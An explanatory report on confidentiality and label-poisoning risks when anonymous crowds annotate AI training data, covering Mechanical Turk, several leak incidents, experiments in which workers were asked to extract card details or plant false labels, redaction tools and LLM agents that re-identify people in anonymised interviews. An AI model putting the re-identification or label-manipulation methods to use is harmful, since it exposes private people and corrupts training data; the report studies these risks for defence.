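# Confidentiality and Poisoning Risks When Anonymous Public Crowds Annotate Training Data

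## Who labels training data and what a public crowd is

Data annotation means attaching human judgement to data so that a machine-learning model can learn from it. An annotator may name the object in a photograph, type out a recording, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. The requester, the organisation that owns the data and pays for the work, often lacks the staff to do it. Since 2005, requesters have been able to post items on a website where almost anyone can register and earn a few cents for each item they label. A public crowd is the pool of workers on such a site, whom the requester neither selects nor knows by name.

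Using such a crowd puts confidentiality at risk because the workers see the data, which may include material that should stay private. The workers also write the answers the model learns from, so a careless worker can degrade the model and a hostile one can try to change its behaviour, which is known as poisoning. Identified employees under contract pose both risks too, and it is an open question how much of the risk comes from anonymity.

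### From a raw file to a training example

Amazon Mechanical Turk was the best-known public crowd for two decades. Many items reached it through SageMaker Ground Truth, a labelling service run by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. For example, a company that wanted a model to spot pedestrians would put its street photographs in online storage with an input manifest, a file that Ground Truth uses to read the data, as AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* explains. It would then create a labelling job and choose the type of workforce, a price per task, a time limit, and the number of workers who would label each photograph, as AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce* describes. A company that set up the job in code addressed it to a workforce whose identifier ended in "public-crowd/default".

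Ground Truth placed the photograph on a web page with instructions and answer controls. On Mechanical Turk, the page became a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT, which Amazon's *FAQs* define as a single, self-contained task that a worker can complete for a reward. A worker browsing the list of open tasks clicked "Accept & Work", looked at the photograph on their own computer, and submitted an answer. If time ran out first, the task went back on the list for someone else. Ground Truth merged several workers' answers into one label and wrote it to an output manifest, which together with the photographs made a training set.

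Requesters who posted directly on the marketplace had 30 days to approve or reject each answer, and did not have to pay for work they rejected for good cause. They had no supervisor to talk to, so withholding pay was their main means of control.

The pedestrian photograph needs a class label, which the worker chooses from a fixed list. A transcription turns speech or an image of text into typed words, so the worker must hear or read all of it. Chatbots also need written examples and preference labels. For a written example, the annotator writes a question and an ideal answer for the model to imitate. For a preference label, the annotator compares two model answers and marks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

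In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI for a living, a worker given the pseudonym Katya describes two projects at Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. For one project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal reply to each, and a detailed list of what made the reply ideal. Each task took hours. For the other, Katya graded conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Such conversations can contain anything the user chose to type, including personal details.

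### Four kinds of workforce

Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2024), in *A typology of artificial intelligence data work*, sort the organisations that do this work by whether they use self-employed workers scattered across the world or employees on their own premises, whether they specialise in AI data, and whether they belong to the company building the model. Confidentiality and poisoning risks depend most on how hard it is to join the workforce.

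Open marketplaces are the easiest for workers to enter. On Mechanical Turk, or its smaller rival Microworkers, a requester posts tasks as an open call and any eligible worker may take them. Requesters on Mechanical Turk could require a qualification, such as a good record on the site or residence in a particular country. Pew Research Center (2016) lists a "Confidentiality Qualification" in its glossary of the site, among those workers could earn.

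Some contractor platforms also use self-employed people working from home, but check applicants before admitting them. At Mercor, an AI interviewed Katya by webcam, and the job offer required a signed contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Prolific, which recruits people for research studies and AI training, runs an identity check with a short face scan at sign-up and repeats it periodically. Some technology companies have built private marketplaces. Microsoft's, the Universal Human Resource System, gets its workers through outside vendors, who make sure the workers sign non-disclosure agreements.

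In a managed workforce, a labelling company hires, identifies and supervises the annotators. A much-studied example is Sama, which *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes as a San Francisco outsourcing company operating across the Global South. Muldoon and colleagues visited its centres in Kenya and Uganda in 2023 and interviewed 46 workers and managers. A large share of the staff had worked there for at least three to five years, and the company kept records of which tasks each person could do. Quality checkers reviewed the output, and clients could send back a bad batch, which requesters on an open marketplace usually could not do.

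Muldoon and colleagues write that outsourcing firms typically guarantee a level of information security that platforms cannot offer. Their judgement concerns supervision, secure buildings and non-disclosure agreements, and it draws on fieldwork and earlier studies rather than a count of leaks at each kind of firm.

The requester's own staff are the most closed group. AWS classes them as a "private" workforce, and its *Set up your workforce* recommends this type for data that needs to stay within the organisation. Staff cost more, particularly in the United States and Europe, so companies often use them for a pilot and send most of the labelling elsewhere.

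### What "anonymous" and "unvetted" mean

Crowd workers are anonymous to the requester, but usually not to the platform. To open an account on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, workers gave a name, an email address and a country of residence. Before they could work, they also gave taxpayer details and a permanent address. Anyone who failed the identity check could not work on the platform. The requester, by contrast, saw an answer and a worker ID of 14 letters and digits. Such workers are more precisely called pseudonymous, the term Prolific uses for its own system, in which researchers see a participant's 24-character ID and only Prolific knows who that is. Workers may know just as little about the requester. Katya's managers referred to the company whose model she was training only as "the client".

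"Unvetted" means that nobody has assessed the worker's honesty, skill or background before handing over the task. In its *Participation Agreement*, Amazon disclaimed responsibility for "performing any screening of Requesters or Workers", although it did check identities. Knowing someone's legal name does not reveal whether they will read the instructions or keep a secret. Amazon did designate some workers as Master Workers, using statistical models of their approval rates, time on the site and variety of work. This was a form of vetting, but it measured whether past requesters had liked the answers, so a worker with an excellent approval rate could still copy everything on the screen.

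Someone other than the verified person may be using a verified account. The agreement barred workers from letting anyone else use their account and from registering through several Amazon accounts. But people do share and sell accounts, and such a rule is hard to enforce without checking the person as well as the password. Prolific repeatedly scans participants' faces for this reason.

The pseudonym was also weaker than most Mechanical Turk workers assumed. Lease, Hullman and colleagues (2013) warned in *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous* that a worker's ID could expose personal information. Amazon used the same ID for the worker's customer profile on its shopping site. Anyone could paste the ID into a search engine and find product reviews, wish lists and often a real name and photograph, according to UT Austin News' *Amazon’s Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* (2013). The researchers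 estimated that half of the 500,000 workers had a public profile and about 30 per cent listed a first and last name, according to The Verge's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers not as anonymous as they think*. Of 1,000 workers they surveyed, 80 per cent either thought requesters had no access to their real names or were unsure.

Lease reported the problem to Amazon, whose staff replied that they were unlikely to break the link and would probably try to educate workers about it instead. Some researchers made the problem worse by publishing worker IDs in their papers and datasets. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021), an article on the ethics of crowdsourcing in language research, gives the example of a 2015 paper with a figure that ranked its workers by ID. Workers who used the site's contact form to query a rejected task also gave the requester a name and an email address.

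All of this exposed workers without giving requesters much protection. Someone who planned to steal or corrupt data could keep an empty shopping profile, so the names a search found probably belonged mostly to people who had no such plans.

### The rise and closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in late 2005, having first built it to help label data for its own store. It is named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human player hidden inside. Kauffman (2026), who came to the site in 2015 and relied on it as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that the tasks ranged from surveys to content moderation, AI training and government work. In 2018 AWS began to promote the marketplace as a source of annotation for SageMaker, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original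 "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Amazon's documentation put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, but according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, that figure was not recent and Amazon has not disclosed how many were still active.

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on 30 July 2026, announced in late August that it would shut the service down, and did so on 30 September. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm that the closure is permanent and that Ground Truth customers can no longer choose the Mechanical Turk workforce.

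Demand for annotation has since grown, and most of the new money goes to companies that select their workers. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from developers of large AI models, according to a report by The Information cited in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026). Its competitors include Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI, which finds experts through its academic network. Recruiters now offer civil rights attorneys $400 an hour for annotation work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

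Prolific is closer to the old model. It advertises more than 200,000 participants, and the people who collect the data normally see only a participant's ID, according to Prolific's *How we protect your data and privacy*. This is still a public crowd by the definition above, although Prolific checks participants' identities when they join. The closure of Mechanical Turk also does not affect labels that requesters have already bought. The Allen Institute for AI, for instance, used Mechanical Turk to build datasets that help models learn common-sense knowledge.

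### Confidentiality and integrity

The two risks correspond to separate security properties, confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means that only people with permission see the data. Integrity, applied to annotation, means that nobody has corrupted the labels, by accident or on purpose. Either can fail without the other. A worker who transcribes a medical recording perfectly and then describes it to a friend has broken confidentiality, but the transcript is still accurate. A worker who labels public photographs at random corrupts the labels without revealing anything confidential. A requester who finds a bad label can replace it, but can't undo the disclosure of a medical recording.

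To protect confidentiality, AWS told customers not to send confidential, personal or protected health information to Mechanical Turk, and a labelling job failed unless the customer declared the data free of personally identifiable information. This relied on the declaration being true. To protect integrity, AWS let customers buy several answers per item and combined them. This weakens confidentiality because more strangers see each item.

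The platform also has access to the data. Under its agreement, Amazon could keep task content and workers' answers and use both to improve its own machine-learning products.

A more closed workforce does not necessarily reduce each worker's access to the client's data and systems. A Mechanical Turk worker labelling photographs might see a few hundred unrelated images, while some Sama employees worked inside the client's own software. The table shows typical arrangements, which vary by project.

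| Workforce | What a worker can see | What a worker can copy | What a worker can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open marketplace | Items in the tasks they open, up to any daily limit | Anything on screen, on an unsupervised home computer | Their own answers, often one vote among several |
| Contractor platform with entry checks | Project instructions and longer material, such as whole user conversations | Anything on screen, though monitoring software may record the session | Ratings, written examples and grading criteria, subject to later review |
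| Managed workforce | Large parts of a client's dataset, sometimes inside the client's own system | Less on supervised premises, and in breach of any non-disclosure agreement | Labels across many batches, which checkers can return |
| Requester's own staff | Potentially the full dataset and the purpose of the model | Whatever their access rights allow | Labels, and sometimes the instructions that other annotators follow |

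## How confidential data leaks from annotation work

An annotator has to see or hear an item to label it, so every annotation job discloses data to somebody. This is harmless for many items, such as street photographs in which workers mark the pedestrians, because the workers learn no more than a passer-by would. But viewing a photograph of someone undressing intrudes on that person's privacy, even if the worker labels it correctly and never mentions it again.

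In their 2014 paper on public crowds, *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems*, Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar call this kind of harm exposure. Hiring only honest workers does not prevent it, because the harm is that a stranger sees the item at all. In exploitation, a worker uses what they have seen, for example by copying a card number from a photograph. Lasecki and colleagues also describe reconstruction, in which someone pieces together details that are harmless separately. For example, a ZIP code, a gender and a date of birth are together enough to identify 87 per cent of people in the United States.

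Giving the same item to several workers, known as redundancy, increases the risk to confidential data. If a fraction *s* of items contain something sensitive and *n* workers see each item, there are on average *s* × *n* harmful viewings per item, so using five workers instead of one multiplies the exposure by five. If each worker independently has a probability *q* of misusing a sensitive item, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 1 per cent, this chance rises from 1 per cent for one worker to 4.9 per cent for five.

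Lasecki and colleagues calculated that 11 workers was the best number in an example that gave equal weight to accurate labels and low exposure. A hospital would presumably give more weight to low exposure and use fewer workers.

### How disclosed data travels further

A worker who has seen an item can copy and post it, or use what it reveals. The requester's instructions, which describe how it wants its model to behave, can also leak. The platform holds the items, the instructions and the workers' details, so carelessness or a hack there can expose all of them together. A competitor can also buy a stake in the platform, which may give it more access to its rivals' work.

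These routes can expose personal data and trade secrets. Personal data is information about an identifiable person, such as a name on a receipt or a face in a video. A trade secret is business information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, such as a method for training a chatbot. A leaked trade secret usually harms the client, which chose the labelling company and can stop paying it, whereas people whose personal data leaks may never have heard of the company and may not find out about the leak.

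### Expensify's receipts on Mechanical Turk

Expensify, a company that processes employees' expense claims, advertised a feature, SmartScan, that read photographs of receipts. On 23 November 2017, Rochelle LaPlante, a Mechanical Turk worker, tweeted about seeing a stranger's Uber receipt with the passenger's full name and the pick-up and drop-off addresses, according to the magazine The Outline. Receipts can also contain email addresses and bank routing numbers, the news site Quartz reported. Expensify had 4.5 million users and 300,000 corporate clients at the time.

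Expensify said it had been running a test. On 15 November it began sending Mechanical Turk 10 per cent of the receipts from non-paying users that needed human review, according to Big Tech Question (2017). At first only Expensify's own staff could process them. On 22 November the company opened the task to anyone on the site, and LaPlante noticed it the next day. David Barrett, Expensify's chief executive, said that hundreds of receipts, belonging to three employees, were visible during this last stage. Expensify denied any data breach. Barrett said that only Mechanical Turk workers could access the receipts, but by Amazon's count there were more than 500,000 of those workers.

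If Barrett's account is right, the leak was small, and strangers saw no customers' receipts during the open stage. LaPlante's Uber passenger could have been one of the three employees. There is no report of a worker misusing a receipt.

Even so, this is the clearest case of exposure through a public crowd. Nobody hacked anything or broke a rule. ConsumerAffairs' *Software company Expensify admits to outsourcing work containing sensitive data* pointed out that Expensify had no direct contract with the people who could open the receipts. The company could have avoided the exposure by restricting the task to its staff, as it had the week before.

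LaPlante named other receipt apps that also used Mechanical Turk, including Ibotta and Receipt Hog. In 2015, the news site Motherboard reported that workers on Crowdflower, another open marketplace, were checking transcriptions of people's voice commands to their Samsung phones. The workers earned one cent for every ten recordings.

### Roomba images posted by contractors

In autumn 2020, gig workers in Venezuela posted photographs that a robot vacuum had taken inside people's homes to online forums where they discussed their work. One series showed a young woman on the toilet, and another picture showed a boy of about eight or nine with his face clearly visible, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Screenshots from Roomba video recording of a woman on the toilet* (2022).

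The machines were development versions of the Roomba J7, made by the American company iRobot. iRobot had sent the images to Scale AI, a labelling company, and some of Scale AI's contractors shared them in private groups on Facebook and the chat service Discord (PetaPixel, *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet*, 2022). MIT Technology Review broke the story in December 2022, two years after the posts. Its reporters obtained 15 images and thought more were probably online.

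iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the reporters contacted it. Colin Angle, its chief executive, defended showing such images to labellers as necessary for training the robots, and said they came from "paid data collectors and employees" who had signed consent agreements. The reporter who investigated the case, Eileen Guo, told the radio programme Marketplace that it was a slight relief to learn that the images did not come from customers.

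Many of the testers felt differently. Nearly a dozen contacted MIT Technology Review, which published their accounts in *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). They had received gift cards worth $30 to $120 for running the robots at home over several weeks. Their agreement mentioned machine learning but did not say that other people would look at the images. It also promised that iRobot would vet outside suppliers for privacy and security and hold them to strict confidentiality. One tester, who worked in IT for a bank, had understood that people would label his videos, but objected to controls so loose that a contractor could export the data. iRobot said it had notified the people in the 15 images, but did not answer when the magazine asked whether it would notify other testers.

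The Venezuelan workers were contractors bound by confidentiality agreements, so this was not a leak from an open marketplace. But as with a public crowd, iRobot had not selected them, and they worked remotely and could freely take screenshots. A confidentiality agreement gives a company grounds to dismiss or sue a worker it catches, but it does not stop anyone from copying a picture. The leak seems more likely to have resulted from the lack of supervision than from anonymity.

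### Smart-glasses footage in a supervised office

The staff Muldoon and colleagues studied at Sama, an outsourcing company, were long-serving and supervised, about as far from an anonymous crowd as an outside supplier's workers can be. Sama employees in Nairobi labelled images and video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation of this work.

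Reporters spoke to more than 30 Sama employees whose job was to label everyday things such as plants and vehicles, according to ChannelNews' *Meta Employees Caught Viewing Intimate Footage Through Smart Glasses*. The employees said they also saw people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as credit card numbers and financial documents. *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) describes a case in which the wearer left the glasses on a bedside table, where they recorded a partner who had never agreed to be recorded.

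Wearers probably recorded some of this footage by accident. The glasses capture an image when the wearer asks the AI assistant about something in view, for example "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?" The technology site UploadVR explains that if the glasses mishear another sound as "Hey Meta", they can capture an image the wearer never meant to take. In the United States and Canada, a continuous conversation feature could also send video clips.

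Meta replied that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with its AI, that its privacy policy mentions this, and that it first filters the data to protect privacy. But The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that the workers could still see faces, bodies and personal documents.

Reports differ on how much choice users had. Gioino writes that the footage came from people who had opted into sharing data for AI training, while The Decoder reports that users could not turn the processing off. *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta began offering an opt-out from training on the glasses' visual data in September 2026.

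Two American users filed a class action on 4 March against Meta and Luxottica, which makes the glasses, accusing the companies of not disclosing that footage went to a subcontractor in Kenya. An amended complaint filed on 31 August extended the case to bystanders who had never owned the glasses, according to The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026). A lawyer for the plaintiffs told Fortune (2026) that many such bystanders had contacted the law firm. The UK's data protection regulator asked Meta for information, and its Kenyan counterpart opened an investigation.

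Less than two months after the story appeared, Meta ended its contract with Sama, which gave 1,108 employees six days' notice. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Sama said nobody had told it of any failing, and a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement alleged that Meta was retaliating against workers for speaking out. Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama began to liquidate in November 2026, citing lawsuits.

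Anonymity played no part in this case. Sama knew who its employees were, and its contracts typically included non-disclosure agreements. The reports do not accuse any employee of copying or posting the footage. The harm was that employees saw the footage at all, and knowing who they are does not reduce that harm. The agreements may even have prolonged it by discouraging employees from telling anyone what the glasses were recording.

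### Contractors reading ChatGPT conversations

People tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, so conversations can be as revealing as video. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published in September 2026 by the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' ChatGPT prompts, including whole conversations. A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and criticises several of ChatGPT's answers. This work is meant to improve the chatbot's replies and is separate from the checks OpenAI makes when it detects that a user may be planning to hurt someone.

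The dashboard leaves out the username but sometimes adds a summary of the user's earlier requests, which can include where they live. A town, an occupation and a medical problem could together point to one person. OpenAI told Cox that it uses software to remove personal details before contractors see the conversations, but acknowledged that some details get through. Contractors are instructed to escalate any task that contains personal information, but they have already read it by then.

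Many users probably do not expect people to read their chats. Some of the prompts Cox saw asked ChatGPT to keep the contents private. In a statement about its long-term plans, OpenAI had written that only serious misuse and critical risks might ever reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". This described future safety checks, so it does not strictly conflict with hiring contractors to rate answers, but users could easily have concluded that hardly anyone reads chats.

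Other developers also use human reviewers, and Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it does. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared chatbot providers' policies and found that every provider reserved the right for humans to read conversations. Only Google's Gemini warned users of this in the interface. Reviewed chats could remain in storage for up to three years after the user deleted them. An earlier study of privacy policies, reported by Stanford University (2025), found that six leading American companies feed users' conversations back into their models and that only some let users opt out.

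OpenAI's reviewers are contractors hired for the job, so this isn't a public crowd either. Their access still shows how hard it is to keep confidential material inside a large workforce. Somebody showed Cox, an outsider, real users' prompts, instruction guides and internal Slack channels. The purpose was to inform the public, and 404 Media quoted none of the prompts, but another person with the same access could have shown them to someone less careful.

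### Labelling instructions and a competitor's stake

The guides Cox saw instruct contractors to steer ChatGPT away from presenting itself as human and from flattering users. Annotators need this detail to rate responses consistently, but a competitor could learn from it which faults a developer is trying to fix and how.

Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI had exposed many such documents by managing projects for Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters viewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, some of them marked confidential. Some of the files also contained contractors' email addresses and details about their pay or performance. Scale AI said that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from its systems.

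This did not require any worker to steal anything. Public links make it easy to give instructions to a large and changing workforce, because the company does not have to grant each person access. But the company also cannot tell who is reading, so Scale AI's documents had anonymous readers even though it had records of its contractors.

In the same month, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to join Meta. Several of Scale AI's clients competed directly with Meta. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale AI that year but now planned to cut ties, according to Reuters. OpenAI and xAI also paused or wound down work with Scale AI. Scale AI said it remained independent and would continue to protect its customers' data.

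There is no public evidence that Meta saw any competitor's material. The clients were responding to the possibility that it could, which was unrelated to who the annotators were. Even if a requester investigates a supplier thoroughly before signing a contract, the supplier can later change owners.

### The Mercor hack

Mercor, the contractor platform that interviews applicants by webcam and checks their backgrounds, lost data in 2026 through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP first tampered with Trivy, a security tool popular with programmers, and so obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's login credentials. On 27 March the group used these to publish two altered versions of LiteLLM, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The altered versions were online for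 roughly 40 minutes and sent passwords and access keys from the computers that ran them to a server the hackers controlled.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, said it had moved quickly to contain the incident, and hired outside investigators. The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the claim.

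According to court filings and the hackers, the data included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. One of those affected filed a class action on 1 April.

Mercor's clients worried more about their trade secrets. The company produced training data for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so its systems may have held details of how each of them chose data, wrote labelling rules and trained models. One breach at a shared supplier can expose the secrets of several competitors. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going.

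The annotators did not cause this breach, but vetting them made its consequences worse. The video interviews and identity documents that Mercor had collected to check its workers made up nearly three-quarters, by file size, of the data the hackers claimed to have stolen, although video files are large. A marketplace that collected less data about its workers would have lost less of it, but it would still have lost its clients' data, because the hackers got in through software that any kind of platform might use.

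### Testing whether crowd workers will steal data

No worker in these incidents is known to have used confidential data for personal gain. Lasecki and colleagues ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk to test whether ordinary workers would help someone else do so.

The experiment used two tasks posted under different requester names. The "target task" asked workers to type out the text in an image. The "attack task" sent workers to the target task and told them to come back afterwards, in some versions with the information they had found there. Each task paid five cents. The experiment had 1,140 participants, with at least 140 in each condition and nobody in more than one. Nothing looked wrong with the request in the harmless versions, but in the malicious ones an attentive worker could see that they were copying someone's card details or giving a false answer.

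| Condition | What the attack task asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Complete the target task normally, then click "done" | 73.8% came back |
| Extraction, harmless | Pass on the text from an obviously fake, computer-generated credit card | 62.1% did so |
| Extraction, malicious | Pass on the text from a photograph of a realistic credit card | 32.8% did so |
| Manipulation, harmless | Type "sun" for a scrawled word that could be "sun", "gun" or "fun" | 75.0% came back, and "sun" was the most common answer |
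| Manipulation, malicious | Type "sun" for the clearly written word "length" | Significantly fewer came back than in the baseline; 28% of those who saw the word typed "sun" |

Even when the attack task asked for nothing improper, only 73.8 per cent of workers came back, so that is the best baseline for the realistic card's 32.8 per cent. By that measure, the realistic card put off more than half of the people who would otherwise have returned. Lasecki and colleagues found no significant difference between the baseline and the fake card. They did find a significant drop when they compared the fake card with a handwriting baseline of 78 per cent, so some workers may have been uneasy about that request too.

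The results matter more for theft than for false labels, because a thief needs only one willing worker. If five recruits each reach a card and each independently has a 32.8 per cent chance of passing on its number, the thief has an 86 per cent chance (1 − 0.672^5) of getting it. To change a label, the recruits usually have to outvote everyone else. They would have failed in the malicious manipulation condition, where the other 72 per cent correctly typed "length", but they would have succeeded with the ambiguous scrawl, where the instruction changed the most common answer from "gun" to "sun".

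In a follow-up, *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015) again found that about a third of workers would hand over potentially sensitive information. Raising the pay for the attack task doubled that share. Some workers instead contacted the researchers about the attack task, much as LaPlante had publicised Expensify's receipts.

The experiment measured how many workers agree to steal data when asked. It can't show how often anyone asks, which depends on how many thieves post such tasks, how quickly the platform removes them, and how many real tasks contain something worth stealing. It also didn't measure how many workers would steal data on their own initiative. The realistic card was a fake, and some workers may have noticed this or guessed that they were in a study. Lasecki and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not explain why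 people complied or refused, and that they tested only Mechanical Turk. They also did not make the same request of identified employees or of contractors under a confidentiality agreement, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 32.8 per cent was due to anonymity.

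## Hiding sensitive content from the people who label it

Encryption protects a file in storage and on its way to a worker, but the worker's browser must decrypt it so the worker can see and label it. A requester who wants to hide something from workers therefore has to change what appears on the screen, for example by deleting names, rewording the text, cutting the item into pieces or covering parts of it. Any of these changes can also remove information the worker needs to label the item correctly.

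*Instance-Privacy Preserving Crowdsourcing* (Kajino, Baba and Kashima, 2014) proposed a measure for each side of this trade-off. Task information loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of answers workers give to the original item and the distribution they give to the altered one, averaged over all items. It is zero if the alteration makes no difference to the answers. Privacy information gain is the mutual information between the altered item and workers' guesses about the secret. It is zero if seeing the item does not affect what they guess. It also counts wrong guesses as a loss of privacy, because a false belief about someone can harm them too.

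A good method keeps both numbers low. Most experiments use simpler measures, such as how accurate the labels are and how many people an attacker can still identify.

### Removing names and other identifiers

The most common method is redaction, in which software replaces personal details in the text with placeholders such as "<NAME>". Older tools look for fixed patterns, such as the format of an email address, and use named-entity recognition, in which a trained model picks out names of people, places and organisations. A worker reading the redacted text can usually still judge whether a complaint is angry or what a customer wants.

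In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free redaction model that can run on a laptop, so a requester can redact text without sending it to another company. For each word or part of a word, the model estimates the probability that it belongs to one of eight categories, including names, addresses, phone numbers, account numbers and passwords. A second step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, so that a phone number is labeled as one item rather than in fragments. Other software then masks the labeled text. OpenAI told Cox that it runs ChatGPT conversations through a version of this model before its contractors read them.

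Such a tool is judged by its recall, the share of personal details it finds, and its precision, the share of what it flags that is personal. OpenAI (2026) reports recall of 98 per cent and precision of 94 per cent on its main benchmark. Recall was much lower in tests on short synthetic examples. The model found only 21 per cent of addresses that appeared on their own, and 41 per cent when a phrase just before the address explained what it was. For phone numbers, the same kind of clue raised recall from 32 to 92 per cent. The model also had trouble with numbers spelled out as words, and with an account number that a speaker gave under a code word mentioned much earlier in the conversation.

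OpenAI warns that its Privacy Filter model can miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials, and can mask public places by mistake. It says the model is "not an anonymization tool" and recommends human review for medical, legal and financial text. But human reviewers have to read the original text, so a smaller group of people still sees the sensitive content.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, independently tested the model on 32 benchmarks. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 at best, was 0.86 on general synthetic text but only 0.46 on medical questions and 0.45 on legal ones. The low scores come mostly from precision of about 0.32, but some of the apparent mistakes were probably correct, because this benchmark counts only details about the person asking the question, so masking a relative's name lowers the score. Recall matters more for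 confidentiality. It was about 0.82 on both sets of questions, so the model missed nearly one personal detail in five. On English financial text it missed half, including employers' names and descriptions of benefits.

Uppala also found that the model almost completely failed to detect people's names in Persian and Ukrainian, with F1 of 0.04 and 0.03. OpenAI's tests showed recall of 86 per cent for Arabic and 89 per cent for Russian. The difference may come more from the texts than the languages. Uppala used a general name-recognition benchmark, on which the model scored only 0.40 even in English, while OpenAI wrote synthetic examples around private details.

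Scores also depend on what the tester counts as personal. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, a 2026 comparison of redaction models, one model found 87 per cent of driving-licence numbers under one set of labels and 30 per cent under another, on the same examples. A requester therefore needs to test a redaction tool on a sample of its own data before relying on the tool.

### Identifying people from what redaction leaves behind

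Even perfect redaction leaves details that together can identify someone, as a ZIP code, gender and date of birth do. A job, a project and the year it began may be enough. Finding the person used to take patient searching, but a language model with web search can now do it in minutes.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, first tried to identify the people behind 1,250 anonymised interviews about AI at work that Anthropic had published. They found 43 matches (3.4 per cent) that passed several rounds of checks, but could not confirm them because the true identities were unknown. They therefore generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best model set-ups named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of these interviews, and took between 41 and 258 seconds on average.

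To test defences, Wen and Li took 143 of the interviews in which at least one model had already identified the interviewee. Twelve model set-ups identified an average of 75 per cent of these people from the original text and 62 per cent after standard redaction. The most successful, Kimi K3, still identified 85 per cent after redaction. Redaction had changed only 0.42 per cent of the characters, because most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases rather than names. Replacing the identifying details with plausible false ones cut the average to 34 per cent, but workers would then be labelling text that contains invented facts.

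These percentages overstate the risk to an average person. Everyone in the study had a public profile online, and the sample of 143 left out all the interviews whose subjects no model could identify. The 3.4 per cent from the real interviews is a better guide to how often redaction fails in a mixed collection, although it leaves out anyone whose identity the researchers could not verify. The attack needs little skill, since a crowd worker could paste a redacted conversation into a chatbot and ask who wrote it.

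Language models can also help with the defence. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a system called AURA, which the researchers tested on 53 of the Anthropic interviews whose subjects they had identified. A model with web search first lists the details that could give the person away. A model then rewrites the interview repeatedly until it can no longer infer those details, and the software compares the versions to find the risky passages. Finally, AURA generates several replacements for those passages alone and keeps the version that leaks least.

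Three attacking models could still identify 26 to 40 of the 53 people after redaction with Presidio, Microsoft's free tool, but at most 7 after AURA's full treatment. Telling a model to anonymise the interview left 11 to 18 people identifiable, and a longer instruction that also listed what to preserve left 23 to 33.

AURA kept 72 to 76 per cent of the information that a researcher might want from the interviews, compared with 96 per cent for Presidio. Li and colleagues did not measure the effect on labels, which would depend on whether the labelling task needs the lost information. For example, a worker checking medical advice might lack the patient's age, but one judging politeness might not notice the changes. AURA also does not guarantee protection against a stronger model released later, and its web searches may reveal details of the original interview to outside companies.

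### Rewriting text under differential privacy

Differential privacy does offer a guarantee, and it holds whatever tools the attacker has. It applies to a program that rewrites text with some randomness, so that the same original can produce many different outputs. Take any two possible originals, *x* and *y*, and any output *z*. A rewriting program *M* satisfies differential privacy if

Pr[*M*(*x*) = *z*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*y*) = *z*] + δ

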